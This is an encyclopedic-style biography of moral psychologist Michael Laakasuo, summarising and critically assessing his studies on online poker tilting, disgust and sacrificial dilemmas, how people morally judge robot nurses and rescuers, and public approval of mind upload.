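# Michael Laakasuo, moral psychologist of robots, artificial intelligence and mind upload

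## Training and early research on poker, moral dilemmas and disgust, to 2017

Michael Laakasuo is a Finnish moral psychologist known for experiments on how people judge robots and artificial intelligence that make moral decisions, and on who approves of copying a human mind to a computer. By August 2026 he was an associate professor at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense. His early research, up to 2017, covered online poker, disgust, and the hypothetical dilemmas psychologists use to study moral judgment.

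### From social psychology to a thesis on poker

Laakasuo studied social psychology as an undergraduate. His master's supervisors, Vilma Hänninen and Pertti Töttö, pressed him to work on the foundations of evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the problems our ancestors faced. The main account of these years is the front matter of his doctoral thesis, *Healthy Individuals’ Decision Making in Online Poker* (2015), but the university is not named there. By 2010 he had a master's degree in social sciences and was arguing in print that social scientists can study evolved behaviour without biochemistry, using the observation, comparison and statistics they already use.

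He went on to doctoral work in cognitive science at the University of Helsinki under Markus Jokela, with a thesis planned on evolutionary psychology. He drafted four or five articles on evolutionary and moral psychology. He also went for training in research methods to Amsterdam, where he held a research position until February 2014. By then his own projects had stalled and his grant money was nearly gone.

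Laakasuo's poker research began as a side project with Jussi Palomäki, a colleague who wrote his own doctorate on the game, and led to a long collaboration. Mikko Salmela joined them as a co-author. Just after Laakasuo left Amsterdam, he heard that a journal had accepted their poker experiment without revisions. Another acceptance followed in June 2014, and he decided to graduate with the work he had already done. He defended his thesis in Helsinki on 29 May 2015. He had never played a hand of online poker. He saw the thesis as a study of decision making and how skill develops, with poker as a convenient setting for observing both.

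### Tilting and the three poker studies

Poker is convenient to study because many of its decisions have a right answer. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand) or call (match the bet). Suppose the pot holds P, calling costs C, and the player would win with probability p. Folding costs nothing more. Calling gains pP − (1 − p)C on average, so it is correct when p is greater than C/(P + C). If the pot holds $100 and calling costs $50, calling is correct when the chance of winning is above one in three. A player who gets all these calculations right will still lose to unlikely cards now and then, and sometimes lose a lot.

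Poker players use the word "tilt" for a run of bad decisions with a loss of control and, by some players' reports, gaps in memory. In a qualitative study before the thesis, Palomäki, Laakasuo and Salmela concluded that tilting is a form of moral anger. The player takes bad luck as a personal insult and wants retribution, so that the world feels fair again. One huge loss or a string of smaller ones can set it off. The player then chases the lost money with worse and worse bets, in one participant's words to "restore the cosmic balance". Experienced players in that study said they had stopped tilting, but in a later survey experienced players reported more tilting, and more severe tilting, than beginners did.

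None of this showed that anger causes the bad decisions, so the first thesis study was an experiment. Laakasuo recruited 459 people with at least a year of poker experience, all but 33 of them men, mostly through poker forums and social media. Each person read one of two randomly assigned stories. In one, the narrator finds their partner in bed with their best friend; in the other, the couple spend an ordinary evening together. Everyone then decided whether to fold or call in five poker hands described in writing. Above the text, some saw a pair of human eyes that followed the mouse cursor, to simulate the presence of other players. The rest saw a black box that tilted as the cursor moved.

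With the eyes on the screen, players who had read the betrayal story made the correct choice 55% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had read the neutral one. With the black box, the story made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that tilting is a social kind of anger, but the evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The effect was tiny (a partial eta squared of 0.009, or about 1% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained), while poker experience accounted for about 8% on the same measure. The thesis also gives inconsistent results for the crucial test of whether the story mattered more with the eyes present. A table gives p = 0.03, but the F value in the text, 3.70 on 1 and 450 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

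An 18-point gap should be a large effect, too, given how little the scores varied overall. The mismatch may arise because the analysis treated gender as a full factor with only 33 women in the sample, which can let a few people shift the adjusted averages. The experiment also had no condition for sadness or fear, so it cannot separate anger from bad mood in general, as Laakasuo acknowledges.

The second study examined an older question from the survey work, whether poker makes people calm or calm people stick with poker. It used the same online questionnaire, this time with all 478 respondents. They completed HEXACO, an inventory of six personality traits, including Emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety and the need for reassurance. A separate scale measured poker experience by combining years of play, hands played, usual stakes and whether the person felt like a professional. More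 experienced players scored lower on Emotionality. The correlation was −0.18, meaning that the two measures shared about 3% of their variation. The link was strongest for the size of the stakes (−0.23) and very weak for years of play (−0.07).

Laakasuo attributed this correlation to selection. He reasoned that emotional stability is partly inherited, so it is probably in place before people start playing, and that nervous people drop out or stay at low stakes. This is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if the game itself had made players calmer, and only a study that followed beginners for years could distinguish the two explanations. The title, *Experienced Poker Players Are Emotionally Stable*, is much stronger than a correlation of −0.18 justifies. The journal put the paper on its cover, and the press in several countries covered it.

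For the third study Laakasuo compared poker experience with a long list of measures of wellbeing and character, in three samples. The main correlations were these:

| Measure | Players | Correlation with poker experience |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gambling (Problem Gambling Severity Index) | 478 | 0.20 |
| Life satisfaction | 478 | −0.02 |
| Distress over poker losses | 478 | −0.19 |
| Dwelling on past failures | 478 | −0.11 |
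| Problem gambling (South Oaks Gambling Screen) | 417 | 0.29 |
| Selfishness when dividing points with a stranger | 417 | 0.03 |
| Social wellbeing | 354 | −0.01 |
| Alienation from society | 354 | −0.10 |
| Self-control | 354 | −0.02 |

Experienced poker players scored like problem gamblers on the standard questionnaires but resembled other people on nearly every other measure. Laakasuo concluded that the questionnaires were at fault. Most of them predate online poker, and they can count a professional player's ordinary work as a symptom of problem gambling.

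He may be right about that, but higher scores on the severity index did go with lower life satisfaction (−0.15) and more brooding (0.15), so the index was detecting some real problems. The thesis also raises the possibility that a correlation near zero hides two groups, one doing well out of poker and the other badly. The survey included no non-players for comparison, and recruiting through poker forums tends to miss people who lost heavily and quit. The data support the claim that, among active players, experience is not in itself a sign of poor wellbeing. A one-off survey of people who are still playing cannot establish the thesis's broader claim that healthy people can play online without major psychological risk.

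### Sacrificial dilemmas as a measuring instrument

Soon after his doctorate, Laakasuo published some of the moral psychology research he had set aside to work on poker. It mainly used sacrificial dilemmas, the best known of which is the footbridge dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. You are standing on a bridge above the track, next to a very large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger into the trolley's path. Pushing is the utilitarian decision because it has the best total outcome, while refusing is the deontological decision because it follows the rule against killing even though more people die.

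Stories like this suit vignette experiments, in which participants read and rate versions of a short story that differ in one detail. The detail can be the agent's decision. An appendix to a later set of experiments, *List of Moral Dilemmas used in the Studies*, gives the footbridge story one ending in which the agent pushes the stranger and another in which the agent does not. The reader rates how moral the decision was from 1 to 7. If researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a reliable difference in the ratings to the detail that changed.

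Psychologists had been using several overlapping sets of moral dilemmas and scoring them in different ways, some with yes-or-no answers and some with rating scales. In *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* (2016), Laakasuo and Jukka Sundvall, who was then also in cognitive science at Helsinki, tested whether the 12 dilemmas that Joshua Greene and colleagues had used in 2008 measure anything consistent. They asked people how acceptable it would be to carry out each sacrifice with their own hands, from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 7 ("totally acceptable"). They ran a pilot with 57 people, then used a laboratory sample of 156, an online sample of 346 Finns, and another of 517 people in Finland and the Netherlands.

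Laakasuo and Sundvall used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden tendencies that could explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together. They found that one general factor was enough. In the laboratory sample it had an eigenvalue (roughly, the number of questions' worth of variation it accounts for) of 4.15, and the next largest eigenvalue was 1.05. The same one-factor model fitted both online samples well once they allowed for two clusters of dilemmas, three about sacrificing children and two about emergencies at sea, in which answers correlated more strongly than the general factor predicted. Some dilemmas were much better indicators of the general factor than others. One about a wounded man on a submarine had a loading of 0.74 in both online samples, while one about forcibly removing a kidney had a loading below 0.5. Laakasuo and Sundvall recommended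 keeping all 12 dilemmas but weighting them.

This work was useful, and the later experiments drew on it. I would not go as far as the paper's suggestion of "a single latent cognitive mechanism".

The paper's suggestion that a single mental mechanism underlies the answers is a larger inference, because answers can correlate for many reasons. The rating scale also partly builds in the result, because it puts the two moralities at opposite ends and nobody can score high on both. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, published in December 2017, argues that utilitarian thinking has two components, willingness to harm one person for the sake of others and impartial concern for everyone's welfare, and that ordinary people often have one without the other. The 12 dilemmas mostly measure willingness to harm.

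### Disgust and the willingness to sacrifice

Once the instrument was ready, Laakasuo turned to a 20-year debate in moral psychology over whether disgust shapes moral judgment. Experiments that tried to make people judge more harshly by disgusting them had produced weak or inconsistent results. One possible reason was that they ignored disgust sensitivity (how easily a person feels disgust) and did not distinguish between different kinds of disgust.

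*Microbes, mating, and morality* (2009), by Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, had separated three kinds of disgust, each with its own evolutionary function. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from sources of disease, sexual disgust from unsuitable partners, and moral disgust from those who break social norms. The accompanying questionnaire has seven items for each kind. People rate how disgusting they would find, for example, stepping on dog poop, hearing two strangers having sex, or seeing someone shoplift a candy bar.

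For *Individual Differences in Moral Disgust Do Not Predict Utilitarian Judgments* (2017), Laakasuo, Sundvall and Drosinou gave this questionnaire and the 12 dilemmas to 1,391 people according to the methods section, or 1,300 according to the abstract. About 80% were Finnish, 65% were women, and the average age was 26. Laakasuo had gathered most of the data himself between 2011 and 2014, the same years as the poker work. By the time the paper came out, he was leading the new Moralities of Intelligent Machines group.

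The three researchers expected people high in moral disgust to give more deontological answers, and expected no relation for sexual or pathogen disgust. Instead, moral disgust had no detectable relation to the answers (a coefficient of −0.03). People high in sexual disgust were less willing to accept the sacrifice, by roughly a third of a point on the seven-point scale for each extra point of disgust (−0.34). People high in pathogen disgust were slightly more willing (0.12).

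The sexual disgust result is more credible than the pathogen disgust result, which depends on the statistical model. The pathogen result appears when the model allows for the overlap between the two kinds of disgust, but Laakasuo and colleagues report that it disappears in an ordinary regression. They explained both results only afterwards, and call their explanations speculation. They suggest that people who are choosy about partners may also be put off by anyone who would coldly kill one person to save five, and so avoid giving that answer themselves. For pathogen disgust, they suggest that losing one sick relative rather than three could have been an advantage in a small ancestral group.

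The paper's title uses "predict" only in the statistical sense. All participants answered the same questions, and the researchers did not randomly raise or lower anyone's disgust, so the study cannot show that disgust changes moral judgment. Moral judgment could instead influence disgust, or a third factor could influence both. Conservative attitudes are an obvious candidate, since earlier research had linked them to sexual disgust. The answers also concern imaginary killings and may be a poor guide to what people would do.

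It is also unclear whether disgust is the emotion that matters. Landy and Piazza's *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which people more sensitive to many other feelings also made harsher moral judgments, and people more sensitive to disgust also judged non-moral matters more harshly. People who react strongly to dog poop may therefore just react strongly in general. That does not easily explain why sexual and pathogen disgust predicted judgments in opposite directions in the Finnish and Dutch data, if the pathogen result is real. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Primarily Associated With Purity-Based Moral Judgments* (Brandt, Wagemans and Zeelenberg, 2018) links disgust sensitivity mainly to judgments about purity, whereas the 12 dilemmas are about killing and injury.

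## The Moralities of Intelligent Machines group and its robot experiments, 2015 to 2023

The Moralities of Intelligent Machines group (MOIM) began as a team in a science competition. It later put robots into the kind of dilemma Laakasuo had used to study disgust, and tested whether people judge a machine's decision as they would a human's.

### From a competition team to a research group

In 2015 the University of Helsinki celebrated its 375th anniversary with the Helsinki Challenge, a competition with a €375,000 prize. Laakasuo entered with five colleagues, who are listed in the Helsinki Challenge's *Moralities of Intelligent Machines*. Palomäki and Salmela had worked with him on poker, and Markus Jokela had supervised his doctorate. Marianna Drosinou and Nils Köbis were doctoral students, in Helsinki and Amsterdam respectively.

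The team planned to show people videos of robots making fatal mistakes and ask whom they blamed. In the University of Helsinki's *How do you punish a robot?*, Laakasuo asked, "But how do you punish a machine? By kicking it to pieces?" The team's larger aim was to create a new discipline, the "moral psychology of robotics". Laakasuo argued that researchers should find out what decisions people want from robots before the robots start making them.

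The team reached the final, and Laakasuo estimated in the University of Helsinki's *Do we demand higher moral standards of robots* that the publicity had been worth at least a year's research grant to him. The university's project register dates MOIM from 31 August 2016 to 31 August 2023. The Kone Foundation supported some of the earliest work, and the main funders after that were the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation and the Academy of Finland. By the time the university announced the group's 2021 robot study, Laakasuo was also a docent in cognitive science, an unsalaried Finnish title that recognises independent research and teaching ability.

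Author lists are the main record of who did what. Palomäki worked on all three lines of experiment described below and led the earlier study that tested the group's robot pictures. Drosinou co-wrote the nursing study and was second author of the rescue study, which Jukka Sundvall led. Mika Koverola was first author of a 2020 paper on sex robots and of the group's questionnaire on attitudes to robots. Anton Kunnari was second author of the questionnaire and third author of the nursing study.

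The General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire by Koverola, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, came out in 2022. They made it because existing questionnaires measured fears about robots and neglected hopes, as they explain in the abstract of *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)*. The HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) lists its four separate scores as comfort around robots, unease around robots, hopes about robots in society and worries about them. Separate scores can show that a person enjoys a robot's company but worries about what robots will do to society, which a single scale from "against" to "for" would hide.

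### The moral uncanny valley

One of the team's first questions was whether a robot's looks affect how people judge it. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori had proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but find robots that look almost human creepy. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. In *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis tested whether moral judgment has a similar dip. According to the paper's contribution statement, Laakasuo had the idea after reading a book on machine morality and watching the film *I, Robot*. He ran the first experiment with Palomäki and the second with Köbis, and analysed the data himself.

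Participants read sacrificial dilemmas with a picture of the agent who made the decision. The agent was a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from *I, Robot* (labelled "iRobot"), or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. In the earlier picture tests, people had found the man and Asimo not creepy, Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. Each participant saw one agent making either utilitarian or deontological decisions, and rated the decisions from 1 ("very immoral") to 7 ("very moral").

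The first experiment tested 150 visitors to a public library in Espoo, and the second tested 398 people online. The main test compared the man and Asimo, taken together, with the two androids. In both experiments, people rated the androids' decisions as less moral (p = 0.02 and p = 0.003). The reported coefficients are 1.37 and 0.81, but each is the difference between two agents' combined ratings and the other two's, so the average gap was about 0.7 of a point in the library and 0.4 online.

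Although iClooney was the creepier android, its decisions did not get significantly lower ratings than Sonny's. Laakasuo and colleagues therefore suggest that the problem may be uncertainty about what kind of thing the agent is. In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception*, Laakasuo described the puzzle as "is it an animal, a human or a tool?" Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis's correction to the paper, which appeared online in March 2021 and in the journal's 2022 volume, only replaced the two graphs of results.

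In a follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed 624 people full-body photographs of a human or one of four real robots. This time appearance made no significant difference overall (p = 0.17), because it had opposite effects on ratings of the two kinds of decision. Utilitarian decisions showed a valley, with the human rated about a third of a point higher than the two creepy robots. For deontological decisions the creepy robots got the highest ratings, which Laakasuo had not predicted. The second creepiest of the four robots drove the pattern. When he adjusted for how creepy people found each agent, the utilitarian valley was no longer significant, but the deontological peak remained.

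A second experiment in the same paper, with 221 library visitors and computer-generated faces, found no valley. Laakasuo concluded that the effect needs photorealistic pictures, but the data are too imprecise to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison ran from −0.53 to 0.82, which just includes the 0.81 found online in 2021. The paper also appears to contain a copying error, because the average rating, spread and reliability it gives for this experiment match those of the 2021 paper's first experiment to two decimal places, even though the people, pictures and number of dilemmas were different.

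These experiments support the claim that a robot's appearance can change moral judgments, but they don't yet establish a consistent rule about which robots people will judge more harshly, or for what.

### A nurse, a patient and an order

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022), by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, starts from a conflict in medical ethics between respecting a patient's wishes and looking after the patient's health. Its story takes place in a Finnish hospital in 2035, where a patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take a medicine. The chief physician has told Lena, a 35-year-old nurse, that the patient must have it, but she knows from experience that it isn't absolutely necessary. In one ending, she follows the order and forces the patient to take it. In the other, she defies the physician and leaves the patient alone. Half the participants read the same story about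 Lena-X, an advanced nursing robot that consults a database and "calculates" which course is better.

An anthropologist first took the forced-medication version to nine homes for elderly people in southern Finland and interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97. They mostly reacted with aversion and fear, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought this would be worse because a human would know what they were doing, but many others said they could at least ask a human for reasons or empathy. The residents were sure that the robot was not responsible, and two thirds blamed the doctor or the programmer.

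In the four experiments that followed, participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, for example that it was "morally right" or "inhumane", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human for forcing the medicine, but the researchers detected no difference when the nurse refused to force it. This is the moral judgment asymmetry in its clearest form, because whether the nurse was a robot or a human affected how people judged one act but not the other.

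The other experiments tested possible reasons for the gap. One described the nurse as either excellent or error-prone, in case people had assumed that the robot was incompetent. Another added that the patient either died of a sudden illness the next day or was unchanged, in case people had feared a worse outcome. A third replaced the chief physician with an AI to see whether the effect depended on having a human in charge.

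| Experiment | People analysed | Version of the story | Robot's deficit for forcing the medicine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story, library | 135 | – | 0.97 |
| Competence, online | 981 | Competent nurse | 0.58 |
| | | Incompetent nurse | 0.68 |
| Outcome, library | 267 | Patient lives | 0.56 |
| | | Patient dies | 0.70 |
| Chain of command, online | 500 | Human or AI doctor | about 0.72 |

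The last figure is half the published coefficient of 1.44, which seems to be the sum of the gaps under the two kinds of doctor. The abstract gives 2,150 participants for the four experiments, but the analysed samples total about 1,880.

The gap appeared every time, which is good evidence that it is real for this story. It was moderate in size, with the interaction between the type of nurse and the decision accounting for 2% to 6% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained.

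People preferred that a competent human nurse defy the order and that an incompetent one obey it, but they made no such distinction for the robot. In an additional experiment with 403 people recruited through student unions, the nurse was described as likable or unlikable. The results were similar. People wanted the unlikable human to follow orders, while the robot's description hardly mattered. When the doctor was an AI, a robot nurse that disobeyed was the most popular of all the disobedient nurses.

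Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders in favour of moral principles such as personal autonomy. The experiments don't fully support this conclusion. In every version, disobeying the doctor is also the only way to respect the patient, and the medicine isn't essential. People may simply dislike seeing a patient forced to take an unnecessary drug, as Laakasuo and colleagues partly concede. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a story in which the doctor orders the robot nurse to leave the patient alone and it disobeys by using force, and I doubt many people would approve of that.

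### Rescue robots and the drunken motorboaters

In the usual trolley story, the deontological choice is to do nothing. A robot that does nothing may annoy people because it seems useless, which is unrelated to moral rules. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023), avoided this problem with a dilemma in which both choices are rescues. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and everyone falls into the water. The lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the two who caused the accident or the innocent fisherman.

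The project consisted of seven experiments with 3,752 people and an open web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, that drew about 19,000 responses. In the first experiment, with 216 people, participants rated the robot one point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the motorboaters. The difference for the human lifeguard was 0.31 points and not statistically significant.

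Sundvall and colleagues then described an android with human-like independent thought and a floating drone that only followed its programming, and in the next experiment they swapped the two minds. People rated the android lower for saving the drunks whichever mind it had, but they rated the drone lower only when it could think for itself. Both a human-like body and a human-like mind may therefore matter, although the experiments were fairly small (186 and 266 people). When there was only one motorboater, so that either choice saved one life, people strongly preferred saving the innocent victim, and the type of lifeguard made no significant difference.

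The web survey covered only robots. When the motorboaters were drunk, respondents rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 on average, and of saving the pair at 2.94. When a mechanical fault caused the crash, the averages were 4.93 and 5.10, so the preference for saving more people was tiny.

The later experiments separated the effect of guilt from that of the number of people saved. In some versions the fisherman was the drunk one, so saving him meant rescuing one guilty person and leaving two innocent people in the water. The android scored 0.69 points lower than the human for that choice in a sample of 912 English speakers, and 0.76 points lower among 811 Czechs. When everyone was equally guilty or equally innocent, people marked the android down by 0.49 points for saving one person instead of two, but not for saving two.

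Across the pooled experiments, people rated robots' decisions 0.17 standard deviations lower than humans'. The gap was 0.29 when the lifeguard saved the guilty and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, when it saved the innocent. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's bad decision more harshly than a human's, but judge good decisions about the same.

The pattern is similar to the nursing result, though the story is very different. Its weak point is that the results partly define what counts as "bad". People objected most when the android saved a sober fisherman instead of two sober motorboaters. Sundvall and colleagues had expected the most objection when all three were drunk, and they say plainly that they guessed wrong. But a theory that people judge robots harshly for breaking the most important rule needs a way to tell in advance which rule that is.

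### Why Asimo escaped the penalty

These results seem to conflict with the 2021 study, in which people judged the man and the plainly mechanical Asimo alike. Laakasuo took this to mean that people don't find the idea of robots making moral decisions strange. But in the nursing and rescue studies, people judged robots more harshly without seeing any creepy faces.

Small samples probably explain part of the conflict. The 2021 paper reports no direct comparison between Asimo and the man, who were grouped together in the main test. About 100 people saw each agent in the larger experiment. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, and the average gap in the rescue experiments was less than half that. The nursing gap was bigger, but it applied to only one of the two decisions, and only about 50 people rated each combination of agent and decision in 2021.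 "Judged alike" should therefore be read as "no large difference found".

The type of decision may also matter. The nurse who uses force and the lifeguard who saves one guilty person instead of two innocent ones each make a choice that most people dislike. A sacrificial dilemma has no obviously wrong answer, so if people penalise robots mainly for clear mistakes, they had less reason to penalise Asimo. Appearance may matter too, since people who read about a robot without seeing it may imagine something more human than Asimo. The android results give this some support, but people also penalised the thinking drone, which didn't look human at all.

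None of this explains why people are harsher on robots. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray had earlier proposed that people dislike machines making moral decisions because machines seem to lack a full mind. Laakasuo objects that a general aversion should apply to every decision, whereas people accept a robot nurse that refuses to use force. But Bigman and Gray asked who *should* make the decision, while the Helsinki group asked how good the decision was. Someone can think that a robot should not make a decision and still approve of what it decided, as the nursing paper itself points out.

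Sundvall offers a simpler explanation in the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, which is that a human's bad decision can look like an understandable lapse, while a robot's looks like a programming error. Laakasuo adds that people hold robots and humans to similar standards but expect robots to meet them more reliably. This fits the nursing and rescue results best, because it predicts a penalty for bad decisions and none for good ones. But it was proposed after the fact, and the experiments did not vary whether people saw the decision as a lapse or a fault. The elderly residents' complaint that nobody can ask a robot for its reasons would also fit the nursing result, and would be easy to test with a story in which Lena-X explains itself to the patient.

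### Judging robots that do not exist

All of these experiments used imaginary robots, and a rating given after reading a short story may not predict how anyone would treat a real one. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis defend the use of dilemmas by comparing them to visual illusions, which are artificial but can still show how a mental system works. In the nursing paper, Laakasuo and colleagues argue that excessive abstraction probably does not explain their results, because the main finding appeared both online and in the laboratory, and in two cultures. They also cite work by another group in which adding pictures to a story made little difference.

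The comparison with illusions is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people think about machines. The argument from replication is weaker, because everyone read nearly the same story. Repeating it shows that people respond consistently to Lena-X, but not how they would respond to a robot at their own bedside. The interviews come closest, because the residents had a personal stake in the question, but they too were reacting to a story.

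The design also limits what the results show about preferences, because each person in the nursing experiments read about one nurse making one decision and never compared the robot with the human. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people asked to choose openly between the alternatives might answer differently. They suggest virtual reality as a next step, where participants could move around inside the dilemma.

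## Research on mind upload and views on AI risk, 2018 to 2025

While the robot experiments were under way, Laakasuo and much of the same group also studied mind upload, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Supporters hope it could let people live forever, and some see it as a route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

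*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021), a PsyPost news report, quotes Laakasuo as saying that he has spent time throughout his adult life with transhumanists, people who favour transforming humans through technology. They had discussed the ethics of uploading among themselves, but moral psychologists had not studied who supports it, who objects, and why. Laakasuo thought someone should find out how ordinary people feel about uploading because it was "such a bizarre idea".

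### The scientist who wakes up in a computer

The research relies on one short story, first drafted by Kaj Sotala of the Foundational Research Institute. A scientist injects himself with microscopic machines that travel to his brain and replace his neurons one by one, copying each neuron's function to a computer. Then the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The procedure goes back to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The researchers chose a version that destroys the brain so that readers would not have to think about two copies of the same person. Readers rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score.

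Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, gave the story to 952 people in four samples. They had no firm theory to test, so they tried many possible predictors in multiple regressions, which estimate how approval changes with one predictor while the others stay fixed. The three that stood out were interest in science fiction, the sexual disgust scale from the earlier dilemma research, and "purity", a scale from a standard morality questionnaire with items such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The table shows how many points approval changes for each extra point on a predictor.

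| Sample | People | Purity | Science fiction | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans online | 268 | −0.25 | 0.10 | – |
| Library visitors in Espoo | 160 | −0.27 | 0.24 | – |
| Library visitors, second study | 221 | −0.27 | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Finnish students online | 303 | −0.14 | 0.21 | −0.17 |

Approval would therefore be about one point lower for someone with the highest possible sexual disgust score than for someone with the lowest. The predictors together explained 32% of the variation in the second library study but 9% among the students.

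Laakasuo and colleagues point out that 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 46% probability (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false positive. They therefore dismissed three other moral scales that predicted approval in only one or two samples. The links with purity and science fiction appeared in all four samples, and the link with sexual disgust appeared in both samples for which the paper reports it. Broad personality traits had no detectable effect.

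The two library studies were also vignette experiments. In the first, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, he swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of using a needle, which might have disgusted people, and his heart either stopped or kept beating. Some participants also read how he felt afterwards. None of these variations made a significant difference, and Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up.

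That conclusion is too strong. The first experiment had about 40 readers per destination, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more between any two destinations. More importantly, every version of the story included an upload. Readers may think a scientist is irresponsible for trying any untested and possibly fatal procedure on himself. Separating that objection from an objection to uploading would require a comparison story without an upload, such as one about a risky drug.

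The paper also seems to report its finding about suicide backwards. According to the abstract, people who condemn suicide were more accepting of mind upload, and the researchers infer that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide. But all four questionnaire items favour a right to suicide, and higher scores mean more approval, according to the methods section. Unless the researchers reversed the scores without mentioning it, the positive coefficient of 0.15 means that people who accept suicide were also more likely to accept uploading. People who feared death also approved of uploading more, but this link weakened from 0.15 to 0.11 and lost significance once the researchers added the disgust scales to the model.

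### The unexplained link with sexual disgust

In 2018 Laakasuo and colleagues suggested that uploading may seem to treat the mind as an object, and that some items on the sexual disgust scale also describe being treated as an object. By 2021 he was less sure of any explanation, telling Dolan that the group had found the link with sexual disgust "over and over again" but could not "make heads or tails" of it.

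The group wrote much more confidently elsewhere that year. In its abstract, the book chapter *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, attributes the condemnation of brain implants and mind upload to innate mechanisms of sexual disgust. The 2018 data cannot establish that, because the researchers did not manipulate disgust. Readers also did not find the story very disgusting, rating it below 3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

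Conservatism is a possible explanation here, as it was in the dilemma research, because people with traditional views may also dislike radical changes to the human body. In the first library study, traditional values predicted disapproval, but no longer did so when the model included purity. The 2018 regressions did not include political conservatism.

### Machiavellianism and the forecast about adoption

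In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo and colleagues (2021) took up a concern from AI safety research that mind upload might appeal mainly to callous and selfish people, who would then abuse it. They surveyed 1,007 English-speaking adults, who answered the 12 sacrificial dilemmas and questionnaires on disgust and "dark" personality traits. One of these traits is Machiavellianism, which combines manipulation with the belief that the ends justify the means.

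The researchers registered their plan in advance and fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several connected relationships at once. Machiavellian people approved of uploading more. Part of the link was direct, and part was explained by their greater willingness to make utilitarian decisions. According to the abstract, psychopathy had no such link, although Dolan describes a weak one. The researchers concluded that their results "substantiate the concerns" and that people with antisocial personalities could adopt the technology disproportionately.

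Moral approval of mind upload is poor evidence for predicting whether people will adopt it. Participants judged whether a fictional scientist had behaved morally, not whether they would upload themselves, and people can answer such questions very differently. In research on self-driving cars that Laakasuo's group cites elsewhere, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to ride in one. Machiavellian people may also be lenient about many things, and a second story about another contentious act would show whether their leniency is specific to uploading.

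Even if approval did translate into demand, "disproportionately" could mean something modest. If, for illustration, Machiavellianism and the wish to upload were normally distributed and correlated at 0.3, the most Machiavellian tenth of the population would make up about 22% of the keenest tenth. That is about twice their share of the population, but the other 78% would still be less Machiavellian people.

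A few unscrupulous people with early access could do a lot of harm, whatever the averages are. But who gets early access would depend on money, law and control of the equipment. The survey measured none of these, though its result is a reason for more research. Laakasuo went further in the interview and suggested that utilitarianism can serve as "a cover or a shield" for self-serving people. The model is compatible with that, but it would look the same if Machiavellian people sincerely believed their utilitarian answers.

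### Souls and the sense that life matters

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) uses data from the same 1,007 people, so it is not an independent replication. Its analyses were exploratory and were not part of the plan registered for the 2021 paper.

The 298 participants who believed that the mind ends at death gave the scientist an average approval of 4.58. The 369 who were unsure gave 4.21, and the 340 who believed in some kind of afterlife gave 3.91. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so even the believers were far from condemning the scientist outright. People also approved less if they had a strong sense of "existential mattering", the feeling that their life is significant in the larger scheme of things. The correlation was −0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in approval. Weaker correlations with having a purpose (−0.08) and finding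 life coherent (−0.09) disappeared once the model included mattering.

These results may mean that uploading appeals, as a substitute, to people who expect no afterlife and don't feel that their lives count for much. That is plausible, but the associations are small, and participants answered the afterlife question after reading the story, which could have influenced their answers. The paper also reports that mattering had a significantly stronger effect on people who were unsure about an afterlife than on those who rejected one, but its figures don't support this. The slopes are −0.28 and −0.18, and each has a 95% confidence interval more than 0.3 wide.

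### A new ontological category

Laakasuo's research on both robots and mind upload rests on an idea about why new technology confuses moral judgment. In the abstract of *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part one)* (2021, the companion to the chapter on transhumanism), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues describe robots and AI as a "new ontological category" that did not exist while the human mind was evolving. The abstract presents this concept as new, but the 2018 upload paper had already credited the phrase to Severson and Carlson's 2010 work on how children think about robots.

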